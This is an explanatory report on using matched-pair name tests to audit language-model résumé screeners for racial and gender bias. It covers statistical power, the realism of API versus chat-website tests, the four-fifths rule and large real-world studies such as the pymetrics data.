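# Testing AI hiring tools for bias with matched pairs: realism and statistical power

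## Matched-pair tests and how they are applied to AI screeners

A matched-pair test looks for discrimination by presenting a decision-maker with two applicants who differ in one respect, such as race or sex, and comparing the outcomes. Social scientists have run such tests on landlords and employers since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers now run them on AI screeners, which score, rank or filter job applications. The screeners discussed here run on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In tests of these screeners, a matched pair is two applications that are identical except for one cue, usually a name that signals race or gender.

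Matched-pair tests are easy to apply to AI screeners, because the screeners take text as input and the name in a text is easy to change. Realistic conditions are harder to reproduce. A manager may well use a language model through a chat website, where a tester working by hand can make perhaps a hundred comparisons a day. Researchers who access the same model through code can make tens of thousands, but usually with a simplified version of the task.

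### From actors to résumés

Paired testing began in housing. According to Turner and James (2015), community auditors in the 1950s sent pairs of testers to ask the same housing provider about the same type of unit, and compared the results. In 1966, the research agency Political and Economic Planning used the method to test employers in Britain. It sent professional actors to apply for the same jobs, first a black immigrant, then a white immigrant, then a white Briton. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, count 30 usable tests of how employers treated black applicants. The black applicant lost out in 27 of them and the white Briton in none. However, the agency had deliberately included firms that immigrants had already accused of discriminating, so these results can't be generalized to all employers.

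Three years later Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with letters, one from a British-born white applicant and one from an immigrant. Letters removed the main weakness of live testers, who differ in manner however carefully they are matched and can unintentionally influence the result if they know the study's purpose. Live testers are also expensive, as the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) notes of audits in general. But the first letter tests were small. For West Indian applicants there were only 27 usable pairs, of which four went against the immigrant and one against the white applicant. Five tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in 12 of the 32 possible sequences (calculation added here).

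Most later work copies a much larger experiment. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They adapted real job seekers' résumés, sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool, and usually sent each employer four, two from each pool. Within each of these pairs, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively white one. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped any that people in Chicago did not readily associate with the intended race.

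They sent 4,870 résumés, half with white names and half with African-American names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. The gap, meaning the difference between two groups' rates of advancing, was 3.20 percentage points, and white names drew 50% more callbacks. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 points for white names but by only 0.51 for African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

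Kline, Rose and Walters used the design on a larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), applying for entry-level jobs through the hiring websites of 108 very large firms. They aimed to cover 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county, and to send each job four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. In total they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones within 30 days. The average gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for the other résumé characteristics (the unadjusted difference rounds to 2.0). The gap varied considerably across firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

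*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a test of fourteen language models, gives the 2022 result as 1.6 points rather than 2.1 and describes it as a gap within employers. The 2022 paper does use the number 1.6, but for other quantities, including one estimate of how widely the gap varies between firms. It is unclear where Gao and colleagues got their figure. The discrepancy affects one of their conclusions. They found a gap of 2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and wrote that it exceeds the gap among human employers, but it is about the same as the 2.1-point gap.

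Neither field experiment used strictly matched pairs, because an employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice. Both teams instead sent résumés that also differed in other ways, and relied on random assignment to average out those differences. A language model that starts afresh with each application cannot detect a duplicate, so testers can send it the same résumé with only the name changed. This is an advantage over testing human recruiters.

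### What the screener does

A language model takes in text and continues it. To use one as a screener, someone writes instructions (a prompt), attaches the application and asks for a verdict. This doesn't require a record of the employer's past ratings of candidates, which older hiring software learned from.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built an example from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. As far as they knew, the district used no hiring algorithm. For each applicant, they gave a language model the job description, the résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They asked it for a prose summary of the candidate's qualifications, then scores from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism, fit and whether to hire.

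To turn scores into decisions, an employer has to choose a cut-off, say 4, and advance everyone at or above it. The choice can matter a lot. When Gaebler and colleagues scored the real applicants with GPT-3.5, Black and Hispanic applicants advanced more often than white ones at a cut-off of 5 and less often at a cut-off of 4, although the estimates were imprecise and the groups may have differed in qualifications. For their matched applications, they compared average scores instead of using a cut-off. The difference between two groups' mean scores is the other common measure of the gap.

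### Three places to test

A tester can meet such a system in three places, and what an outsider can see and control differs in each.

A web-interface test is run through the chat website or app that ordinary users see. The tester pastes in a job advertisement and a résumé and asks whether the person deserves an interview, as a busy manager might. The tester controls the wording and the files, and sees the same answer a manager would see. The company that runs the site controls much of the rest. It adds instructions that users do not normally see, fixes the technical settings, and can change the model without much notice. If the site has a memory feature, details of one application can carry over into the next unless the tester switches it off. A person also has to carry out each run, which is one submission of one application to one screener.

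In an API test, the tester bypasses the website and writes software that calls the model directly through its programming interface (API). The software can specify the model version, supply the standing instructions and record every answer. It can often also set the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. This is close to ideal for studying the model. But the tester has to guess how an employer might use it, including the instructions, the format of the résumé and the form of the answer. The same model may also answer differently on the website.

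Testers can also use matched pairs on the finished hiring product that a software vendor sells to employers. This product may combine a language model with the vendor's own prompts, résumé-reading software and cut-offs, and each client may adjust it. The vendor, or a client with the vendor's permission, can enter matched pairs directly, but an outsider usually has to submit them as job applications.

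Kline and colleagues, whose fieldwork predates language-model screeners, had to fill in online forms and answer personality tests, and they spaced successive pairs a day or two apart to avoid detection. Some firms dropped out of later rounds because of new technical barriers on their websites. The researchers could observe only whether an employer got in touch, not whether a program or a person had turned an applicant down. Their closest evidence on that question was indirect. Gaps in contact rates differed little between the outside companies whose software ran the firms' hiring sites, which suggested to them that screening algorithms did not explain the differences between firms.

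Outsiders do get some published numbers from New York City, where Local Law 144 has since July 2023 required an independent bias audit when employers use automated tools to classify or recommend candidates. The auditor compares selection rates across race and gender groups. This comparison can reveal adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower selection rate for one group among real applicants, whatever the cause, but it does not isolate the effect of a name. The audits also depend on employers deciding that the law covers them, and Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only nineteen published audits in the first six months.

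The three places differ most in realism, meaning how closely a test's materials, task and setting match the use it is meant to inform. A web-interface test is realistic for a manager who pastes résumés into a chatbot. It is much less realistic for a corporation that filters thousands of applications through a vendor's product, and a well-designed API test may be closer to that use.

### One pair, from résumé to decision

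In their API test, Gao and colleagues start with a real job posting (firm, title, location and date). They build one candidate profile for it, with schooling, past jobs, age and gender, and make two copies. They give one copy a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name, using the lists from the field experiments.

Their software then calls the model separately for each of the two profiles. Each call contains the same instructions, followed by the job posting and the profile. The instructions tell the model to act as a hiring manager deciding whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The model must reply only "yes" or "no". With the temperature set to zero, the software records one answer for each profile.

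Four results are possible: yes to both, no to both, yes only to the white-named copy, or yes only to the Black-named copy. A pair whose two members receive different decisions is a discordant pair. Only discordant pairs affect the gap, and a little algebra (added here) explains why. Out of *n* pairs, let *a* be the number in which both copies advance, *b* the number in which only the white-named copy does, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named copy does. The white-named copies advance at a rate of (*a* + *b*)/*n* and the Black-named copies at (*a* + *c*)/*n*. Subtract one from the other, and *a* cancels:

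gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs, of which 953 were discordant in favour of the white name and 443 in favour of the Black name. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024 = 0.0212, or the 2.12 percentage points they report. In the other 94% of pairs, the answer was the same for both names.

Dividing by all the pairs shrinks the measured gap when most employers reject both applicants. Riach and Rich illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose 100 employers each receive applications from a man and a woman, both aged 25. Forty invite only the man, 20 only the woman, 20 both and 20 neither, so the gap is (40 − 20)/100, or 20 points. If the applicants are 50 instead, suppose 80 employers reject both outright, 10 invite only the man, five only the woman and five both. The gap falls to (10 − 5)/100, or 5 points, although employers who invite only one applicant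 still prefer the man two to one. Riach and Rich would leave out the pairs in which neither applicant succeeds, which gives 25% at both ages (20/80 and 5/20). Other researchers count those pairs as equal treatment. Either choice is defensible, but if a screener rejects or accepts nearly everyone, a small gap may be a poor guide to how it treats close cases.

How much a test can reveal also depends on its power, the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if that gap exists. Adding pairs increases power, but power is lower for cues that appear on few résumés. Kline and colleagues used 83,643 applications, but only about 8% of their résumés listed membership of an LGBTQ school club. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate, was about three times as large for club membership as for race.

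It is hard to make a test both realistic and statistically powerful, because the setting closest to ordinary use usually allows the fewest trials. If a person needs two minutes to open a fresh chat, paste in an application and record the answer, repeating the race test of GPT-3.5-turbo by hand would take 24,024 × 2 runs × 2 minutes, or about 1,600 hours. That is 40 weeks of full-time work for one model. (The two minutes are an assumption, and the calculation is this report's own.) Kline and colleagues did test a large sample in a real setting, but they needed five waves of applications, purpose-built software and about thirty volunteers, and they still could not separate the screening software's decisions from the recruiters'.

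A tester can complete 240 runs, or 120 pairs, in one eight-hour day. If the website behaved exactly as the API did for Gao and colleagues, on average 120 × 953/24,024 = 4.8 of those pairs would be discordant in favour of the white name and 120 × 443/24,024 = 2.2 in favour of the Black name, or about five against two. Seven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven in 58 of the 128 possible sequences, so a typical day of testing could not distinguish a gap as large as the one among big American employers from chance.

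## What changing a name measures, and what it leaves out

The 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo is a causal effect of the name, because everything else in the application stayed the same. Applications with a white name received more yes answers than those with a Black name. Few hiring statistics can support a causal claim, but this one covers only one model's answers about one set of invented candidates. People who ask whether an AI screener is biased usually want to know something broader, such as whether Black applicants to a real employer do worse because the employer uses it.

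### The average effect of a cue

Take one application, number *i*. Let *pᵢ*(white) be the probability that the screener advances it under a white name, and *pᵢ*(Black) the probability under a Black name, with the rest of the text unchanged. The effect of the name on that application is the difference between the two, and a matched-pair test estimates the average difference over all *n* applications:

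average effect = sum of [*pᵢ*(white) − *pᵢ*(Black)] / *n*

If the screener always gives the same answer to the same text, each probability is either 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to (*b* − *c*)/*n*, as in the previous section.

An average near zero doesn't mean that names have no effect, because a name can help in some applications and hurt in others. In the GPT-3.5-turbo test the answer changed with the name in about 6% of pairs, nearly three times the net gap. (Some of those changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently twice.)

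The average effect also depends on the model version, the instructions, the jobs, the résumés and the pool of names. Changing any of these may shrink the effect or even reverse it. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of their 801 real teaching applications, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral score them. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, though the gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. GPT-3.5's results were close to the average across the eight models. So two API tests of the same family of models, both with large samples, found effects in opposite directions.

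It is hard to say why, because the tests differed in several ways. One used real applications from teachers and had the model write a summary, then give a score from 1 to 5. The other used invented profiles for many kinds of job and had the model answer only yes or no. The names also differed, and perhaps the model versions. Gaebler and colleagues found the pattern fairly stable within their own set-up. They reworded the prompt, dropped the summary, removed the interview transcripts and added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. The gaps on GPT-3.5 changed only modestly. This is decent evidence about how GPT-3.5 rates teaching applications, but much weaker evidence about its use in hiring generally.

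In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the study, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that the gaps come from post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct biases. The later work covers 11 models. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary from Wharton, the business school where one of the researchers works, describes the differences as often just a few percentage points.

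*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who used applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between rating candidates and ranking them produced effects similar in size to the demographic ones.

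### What a name stands for

Testers choose names to signal race or gender, and models pick up the signal. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state each synthetic applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. The exceptions were mainly weaker models that gave no usable answer. But this check only establishes that the name conveys race, and doesn't test what else it conveys.

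Class is the most obvious trait, besides race, that a name may signal. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, includes a check in which four models classified its names by race, gender, socioeconomic status and familiarity. All four identified the intended race every time, but their status classifications varied widely. One model classed 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, while another, Qwen, classed none of them as lower status. The figure for a panel of people was 56%. No model classed a white-coded name as lower status. A gap in results between the Black-coded and white-coded names could therefore reflect race, class or both, and the mix may differ between models.

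*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between the status a model associates with a name and the effect of that status on the model's decisions. If a model, when asked, links a surname to an elite university, a tester still has to find out whether that association changes any hiring decision.

A tester who tries to weaken the class signal by choosing Black names that suggest a higher social class is likely to weaken the race signal as well. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, cites research by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis on how people perceive the names used in such experiments. People linked names common among highly educated mothers less strongly to the mothers' race than they did names common among less educated mothers of the same race.

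Names can also hint at age, because they go in and out of fashion, and at region or national origin. *AgentFairBench* concludes that its Hispanic-coded names did not isolate race, and does not interpret any result for those names as a race effect. An unfamiliar name might also draw a different judgement simply because it is rare.

If an applicant called Lakisha loses an interview, it makes little difference to her whether the screener reacted to her race or to her presumed class, but the distinction matters more for predicting what happens to other applicants. Many Black applicants have names that give little indication of race, and a test of very distinctive names may overstate the effect on them. Gaebler and colleagues drew names from North Carolina's voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from them, and kept the twenty highest-scoring pairs of first and last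 names for each group. This is a sensible way to get a clear signal, but it selects the most extreme names in the file. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a résumé-screening study with a pool of 320 first names, uses its race and gender labels only as shorthand for what the names signal, which seems the right way to interpret any name test.

### The rest of the application

Real applicants differ in much more than their names, including their colleges, past jobs and writing styles, and some of these differences correlate with race or gender. Adverse impact includes the effects of all these differences, which a matched-pair test removes by design.

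An invented example (this report's own) shows how the two measures fit together. Suppose a screener advances 30% of an employer's white applicants and 22% of its Black applicants, a difference of 8 points. Now give every Black applicant a white name, leave the rest of each application alone, and suppose the screener advances 24% of them. The 8 points then split into two parts:

30 − 22 = (24 − 22) + (30 − 24) = 2 + 6

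The first part of the gap between Black and white applicants is the effect of the name on the Black applicants' own applications, which a matched-pair test can estimate. The second part is the difference that remains when everyone has a white name. It may reflect experience that the job requires or something irrelevant that the screener rewards. A name test can't distinguish between these because it doesn't compare different people's careers. The two parts can have opposite signs, so a screener that slightly favours Black names, as many did in the teacher study, could still advance fewer Black applicants overall.

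Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical screener that deletes names, pronouns and other obvious markers before scoring applicants. A name test would correctly show no effect, but the screener could still respond to race through other details. They therefore call the method a conservative measure of disparate impact.

They also tried the deletion on their real applicants. Removing names, pronouns and similar markers changed individual scores but had little effect on the ratios of selection rates between groups. They then trained a simple statistical model on numerical representations of the redacted text, and it could still predict race and gender quite accurately. This shows that the information is still available in the text, but not that the screener uses it.

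Changing only the name may miss bias triggered by how an applicant writes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarizes two relevant studies. In one, language models made racially biased decisions on the basis of dialect alone. In the other, nine models inferred applicants' demographic identity from the prose of de-identified résumés.

A new name may clash with other details in an application, such as a women's college or a mention of a husband. To avoid this, Gaebler and colleagues changed titles and pronouns to fit the name, assigned each synthetic applicant one of three large Texas universities at random, and blanked out references to spouses, parenthood and ethnic background. These changes make the comparison cleaner, but they leave the applications with fewer personal details than real ones. The test also measures the combined effect of the name,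 title and pronouns.

### The four-fifths rule and New York's audits

American employment law addresses the broader question by comparing selection rates between groups. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), it has also covered some practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group more than others, which lawyers call disparate impact.

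In 1978 four federal agencies adopted guidelines that include a rule of thumb for spotting such practices, the four-fifths rule. Enforcement agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In the invented example above, the ratio is 22/30 = 0.73, which is below the 80% threshold. Under an earlier edition, smaller differences may still count as adverse impact where they are significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010).

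Even when the ratio is low, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the complaining party can answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The complaining party must also show that the practice caused the disparity, which means comparing how the applicants fared under it with how the same applicants would have fared under some other way of choosing. A matched-pair test measures a different effect, that of changing the applicant while the practice stays the same.

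The rule may not survive in its present form. In June, the Justice Department concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional, objecting that they allow liability for unequal outcomes alone and pressure employers to make decisions by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review wrote that the commission projected final action in November 2026 in its agenda, to take effect in January 2027. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

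New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same calculation. For each race and gender category, an independent auditor divides the selection rate by that of the most selected category. The result, called the "impact ratio", is published, but the law does not require the employer to act on a low one.

Impact ratios can be very noisy, even with hundreds of applicants. About 360 of the 801 applicants in the teacher study were Black and 312 were white, and 23% of all applicants received the top score. (The shares that Gaebler and colleagues give for the four scores add up to 110%, so the 23% may be slightly off.) If the true rate was 23% in both groups, this report calculates that the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio would be √[(0.77/0.23) × (1/360 + 1/312)] = 0.14, and 95% of samples would give a ratio between e^(−1.96 × 0.14) = 0.76 and e^(1.96 × 0.14) = 1.32. An even-handed screener's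 ratio could therefore fall below four-fifths by chance. Matched pairs avoid much of this noise because they compare each application with itself under another name.

### Why the cut-off matters

Selection rates also depend on how many people the employer wants to advance. The following calculation, again this report's own, shows how much.

In this example, scores in the favoured group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores in the other group have the same spread but a mean of −0.1. This difference is small, since a randomly chosen person from the favoured group would outscore one from the other group about 53% of the time. If the employer advances the top 5% of the favoured group, the cut-off score is 1.645. That score is 1.745 standard deviations above the other group's mean, so 4.05% of that group advances. The ratio of selection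 rates is 4.05/5 = 0.81.

Repeating these steps for other cut-offs gives:

| Favoured group advancing | Cut-off | Other group advancing | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.842 | 17.3% | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.05% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 0.76% | 0.24 | 0.76 |

For the same screener and the same difference in scores, the ratio of selection rates falls as the employer becomes more selective, while the gap in percentage points shrinks. The ratio drops below four-fifths when the employer advances fewer than about 3.7% of the favoured group, so a company with hundreds of applicants per vacancy could fail the four-fifths rule with a screener that would pass at a company with ten. An audit that counted everyone above the median score as selected would give a ratio near 0.92 even if the employer interviewed only the top 1%.

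This makes it risky to apply a result from one test to another use. If a model giving yes-or-no answers approves half the candidates in a test, the gap in percentage points may greatly overstate the gap at an employer who advances one in a hundred, and the ratio will understate the disparity there.

Real scores don't follow a smooth bell curve. A model that scores from 1 to 5 gives the employer only a few possible cut-offs, and a large share of applicants may score exactly at one of them. The groups also don't always differ by a simple shift in scores. A simple shift could not produce the reversal between cut-offs of 5 and 4 in the teacher study, which would require a difference in the spread of the scores, or just chance.

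### Four million real applications

The largest study of a deployed hiring tool so far examines adverse impact without using matched pairs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, which screened applicants for other firms. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

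Pymetrics scored applicants to these employers on how they played 12 or 16 online games, not on their résumés. The games were meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". Employers were likely to reject anyone below that threshold without further review, since the average position drew 2,404 applications.

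Pooled across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached a similar conclusion from pooled data.

Bommasani and colleagues then repeated the comparison one position at a time, which they argue is how the federal guidelines intend it. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, after a correction for testing hundreds of positions at once. By this standard 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%, had adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants the figures were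 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives 26% as a share of Black applicants. In the paper it is the share of applications, and the share of applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.7%.)

Disparities this common can vanish from the total when they cancel out. The summary gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Dilution by positions with no disparity may matter more here, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. In an example invented for this report, ten positions each have equal numbers of Black and white applicants. Nine of them advance 60% of both groups, and the tenth advances 60% of white applicants but 30% of Black applicants. The pooled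 rate for Black applicants is (9 × 60 + 30)/10 = 57%, and the ratio is 57/60 = 0.95, although the ratio at the tenth position is 0.5.

Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City lets a vendor supply data from several employers for its audits, and that the official worked example appears to merge all of it. An audit of merged data could miss what they found.

The data also show how rejections accumulate, which tests of single decisions leave out. Pymetrics kept a person's game results on file for 330 days and used them for every application made through it in that time. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, where many firms made their own choices, rejections across firms looked independent. A small gap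 in a widely used screener could therefore matter more than the same gap at one employer.

These data are unusually strong evidence about real use because the applicants wanted the jobs, the employers acted on the results, and the sample is far larger than in any name test. But only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 who did. They expect that this led them to underestimate the adverse impact. They also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance, so they could not say how much of the disparity reflected real differences in suitability.

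The data also cannot isolate the effect of a name. The models scored game play, so changing the name on an application would not have changed its score. A matched-pair test of names would therefore have found a gap of exactly zero, even at the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. A language model that reads résumés processes names, colleges and prose, so its scores could depend on the name, produce adverse impact through the other details, or both. Bommasani and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to résumé screening.

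## What makes a test realistic

The pymetrics data came from real hiring, whereas the tester in a matched-pair test has to imitate hiring and may get some parts right and others badly wrong.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides realism into three parts, following the psychologist Mark Schmuckler. Content is what the model reads, which in hiring means the résumé and the job advertisement. Task is what the model does with them, such as scoring a candidate, ranking several or answering yes or no. Context is the technical setting. On a chat website, this includes the company's hidden instructions, any memory of earlier chats, tools such as web search, and the routing system that decides which model answers.

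Three tests of AI screeners compare as follows:

| Test | Content | Task | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invented profiles, real job postings | Yes or no to a phone screen | API |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real teaching applications, edited | Write a summary, then score from 1 to 5 | API |
| *Fairness Is Not Enough* | Three invented résumés, jobs at real companies | Score from 1 to 100, then give reasons | Free chat websites |

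None of these tests is the most realistic in every column. The teacher study used real applications, but its setting was a guess. The chat-website audit used a real setting but only three résumés. People who call web-interface tests realistic usually mean that the setting is realistic.

Details that seem trivial can matter too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial tools that predict applicants' personalities. Both tools' results were unstable when the auditors changed things irrelevant to the job, such as the résumé's file format.

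### How employers reach a language model

The case for testing through the web interface rests on three claims: managers paste résumés into chat apps, the apps behave differently from the API, and a test on the website reproduces what managers do. Kevin Webster makes this argument in *Fairness Is Not Enough* and describes his procedure as one that a hiring manager "might plausibly use". The survey he cites found that half of managers use AI in decisions about people who already report to them, such as promotions, raises and dismissals. This is weak evidence that managers use chat apps to screen applicants.

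Somewhat better evidence comes from HR departments. According to the trade site TechIntelPro, the research firm Sapient surveyed 9,886 HR professionals in 2025 and found that 31% of organisations used some form of AI. Of those, 58% used ChatGPT and only 9% used HR applications with AI built in. About 18% of all organisations therefore used ChatGPT for HR, and 3% used applications with built-in AI (calculated here from the survey figures). Use has probably grown since then. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), a report by SHRM, an association of HR professionals, found that 46% of organisations expected to use AI in HR that year.

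Chatbots seem to be the more common tool for HR work in general. But HR work includes drafting job advertisements and policies, and these figures don't show how many organisations use ChatGPT to judge résumés.

Surveys of recruitment are more relevant, but they don't distinguish between the routes. *Future of Recruitment Technologies 2025-26* (2025), from the HR research company HR.com, reports that 14% of organisations use AI extensively in recruitment and another 49% use it to some extent. Khan (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells résumé software. Of those managers, 71% used applicant tracking systems, which store and sort job applications, and 19% used AI to screen out applications before a human saw them.

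Software that rejects applications before anyone reads them is probably part of a hiring product rather than a chat app used by a manager. A manager who spent two minutes on each application would need 80 hours to paste the 2,404 applications for an average pymetrics position into a chat app (calculation added here), so pasting by hand is probably most common at small employers and for shortlists. Surveys also count organisations or managers rather than applications, and one large employer's filter may process more applications than hundreds of managers do by hand.

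A better survey would ask recruiters the interview questions from *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of generative AI in recruiting. These covered which model people used, whether it was general or adapted to the company, whether the account was personal or business, and what information they gave the model.

The main objection to web-interface tests is that many hiring products call a language model through its API, so an API test may be closer to them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT, identifies enterprise customers and software engineers as the API's users. But most researchers don't have the vendors' instructions, so they write their own. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's standing instructions can alter its biases. An API test with improvised instructions may therefore not closely resemble either a hiring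 product or ordinary use of the web interface.

### The same questions by both routes

The best evidence on whether the website behaves differently comes from Wang and colleagues, who put identical questions to seven systems by both routes. The systems were two versions of ChatGPT (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. The study didn't test résumé screening.

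The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are standard question sets with fixed scoring rules. Six test general abilities such as school science and arithmetic. The other three test specialist knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (the tendency to side with whoever is asking).

For the website half of the study, a person logged in to paid accounts, and software then opened a browser, typed in each question and saved the answer. To rule out differences caused by updates, the software waited until every session was ready and then submitted a question by both routes within seconds. The researchers switched off memory and chat history. They also disabled web search and other tools, except on Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to search. They ran each question five times by each route between March and May 2026.

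They sent at most 150 queries in any three hours, to respect the companies' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. That allows an average of at most 25 matched pairs an hour, so a large test is slow even when automated. By contrast, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, sent 395,200 prompts through OpenAI's API in about 24 hours, for $107.60.

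Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API, with gains from 1.9 points (Gemini in Thinking mode) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The differences on single benchmarks varied much more. On the sycophancy benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% on the website. On some other benchmarks, scores were slightly higher on the website.

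The mean of the nine benchmark differences is 3.5 points, but it falls to 2.4 without the sycophancy benchmark (calculation added here). Sycophancy could still matter in hiring, for instance if a manager's question reveals which candidate the manager prefers.

Answers were also less consistent on the website than through the API. Wang and colleagues found that when the same question was run twice by the same route, one run was right and the other wrong 5.2% of the time on the website and 3.1% through the API. In a matched-pair test, such disagreements would produce extra discordant pairs that have nothing to do with the names.

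The systems' ranking also changed. The average correlation between their API and website rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was lowest where the systems scored almost the same. It was 0.11 on a general-knowledge benchmark where scores ranged only from about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on the specialist-knowledge benchmark, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

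### The social-bias benchmark

Wang and colleagues drew 200 questions from BBQ, the benchmark closest to hiring. Each question is about a short story involving people from different social groups. Two of the three answers name a person or group, and the third is "Not enough information". A model that relies on stereotypes will sometimes choose a person or group when it should not.

The two GPT models swapped places on this benchmark:

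| Route | GPT 5.3 Instant | GPT 5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| API | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Website | 93.9% | 90.8% |

Someone who used the API scores to choose the less biased model for the website would have picked the worse of the two. However, the differences are small. The models were 1.3 points apart on the API, which is fewer than three questions out of 200. They were 3.1 points apart on the website, but three ChatGPT accounts all running GPT 5.3 Instant differed by about as much, scoring 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The difference between accounts was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but it makes the change in ranking less convincing.

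The paper also describes its set-up inconsistently. The main text describes a fresh chat for every question, but an appendix describes asking the 200 BBQ questions one after another in a single conversation. The difference probably didn't affect the results much. When the researchers reran the benchmark with every question in its own chat, GPT 5.3 Instant's score fell from 93.9% to 93.7%, and Claude Haiku's from 84.0% to 83.1%.

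### Making the API behave like the website

Testers could run tens of thousands of trials in a realistic context if they could reproduce the website by changing the API's settings. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways.

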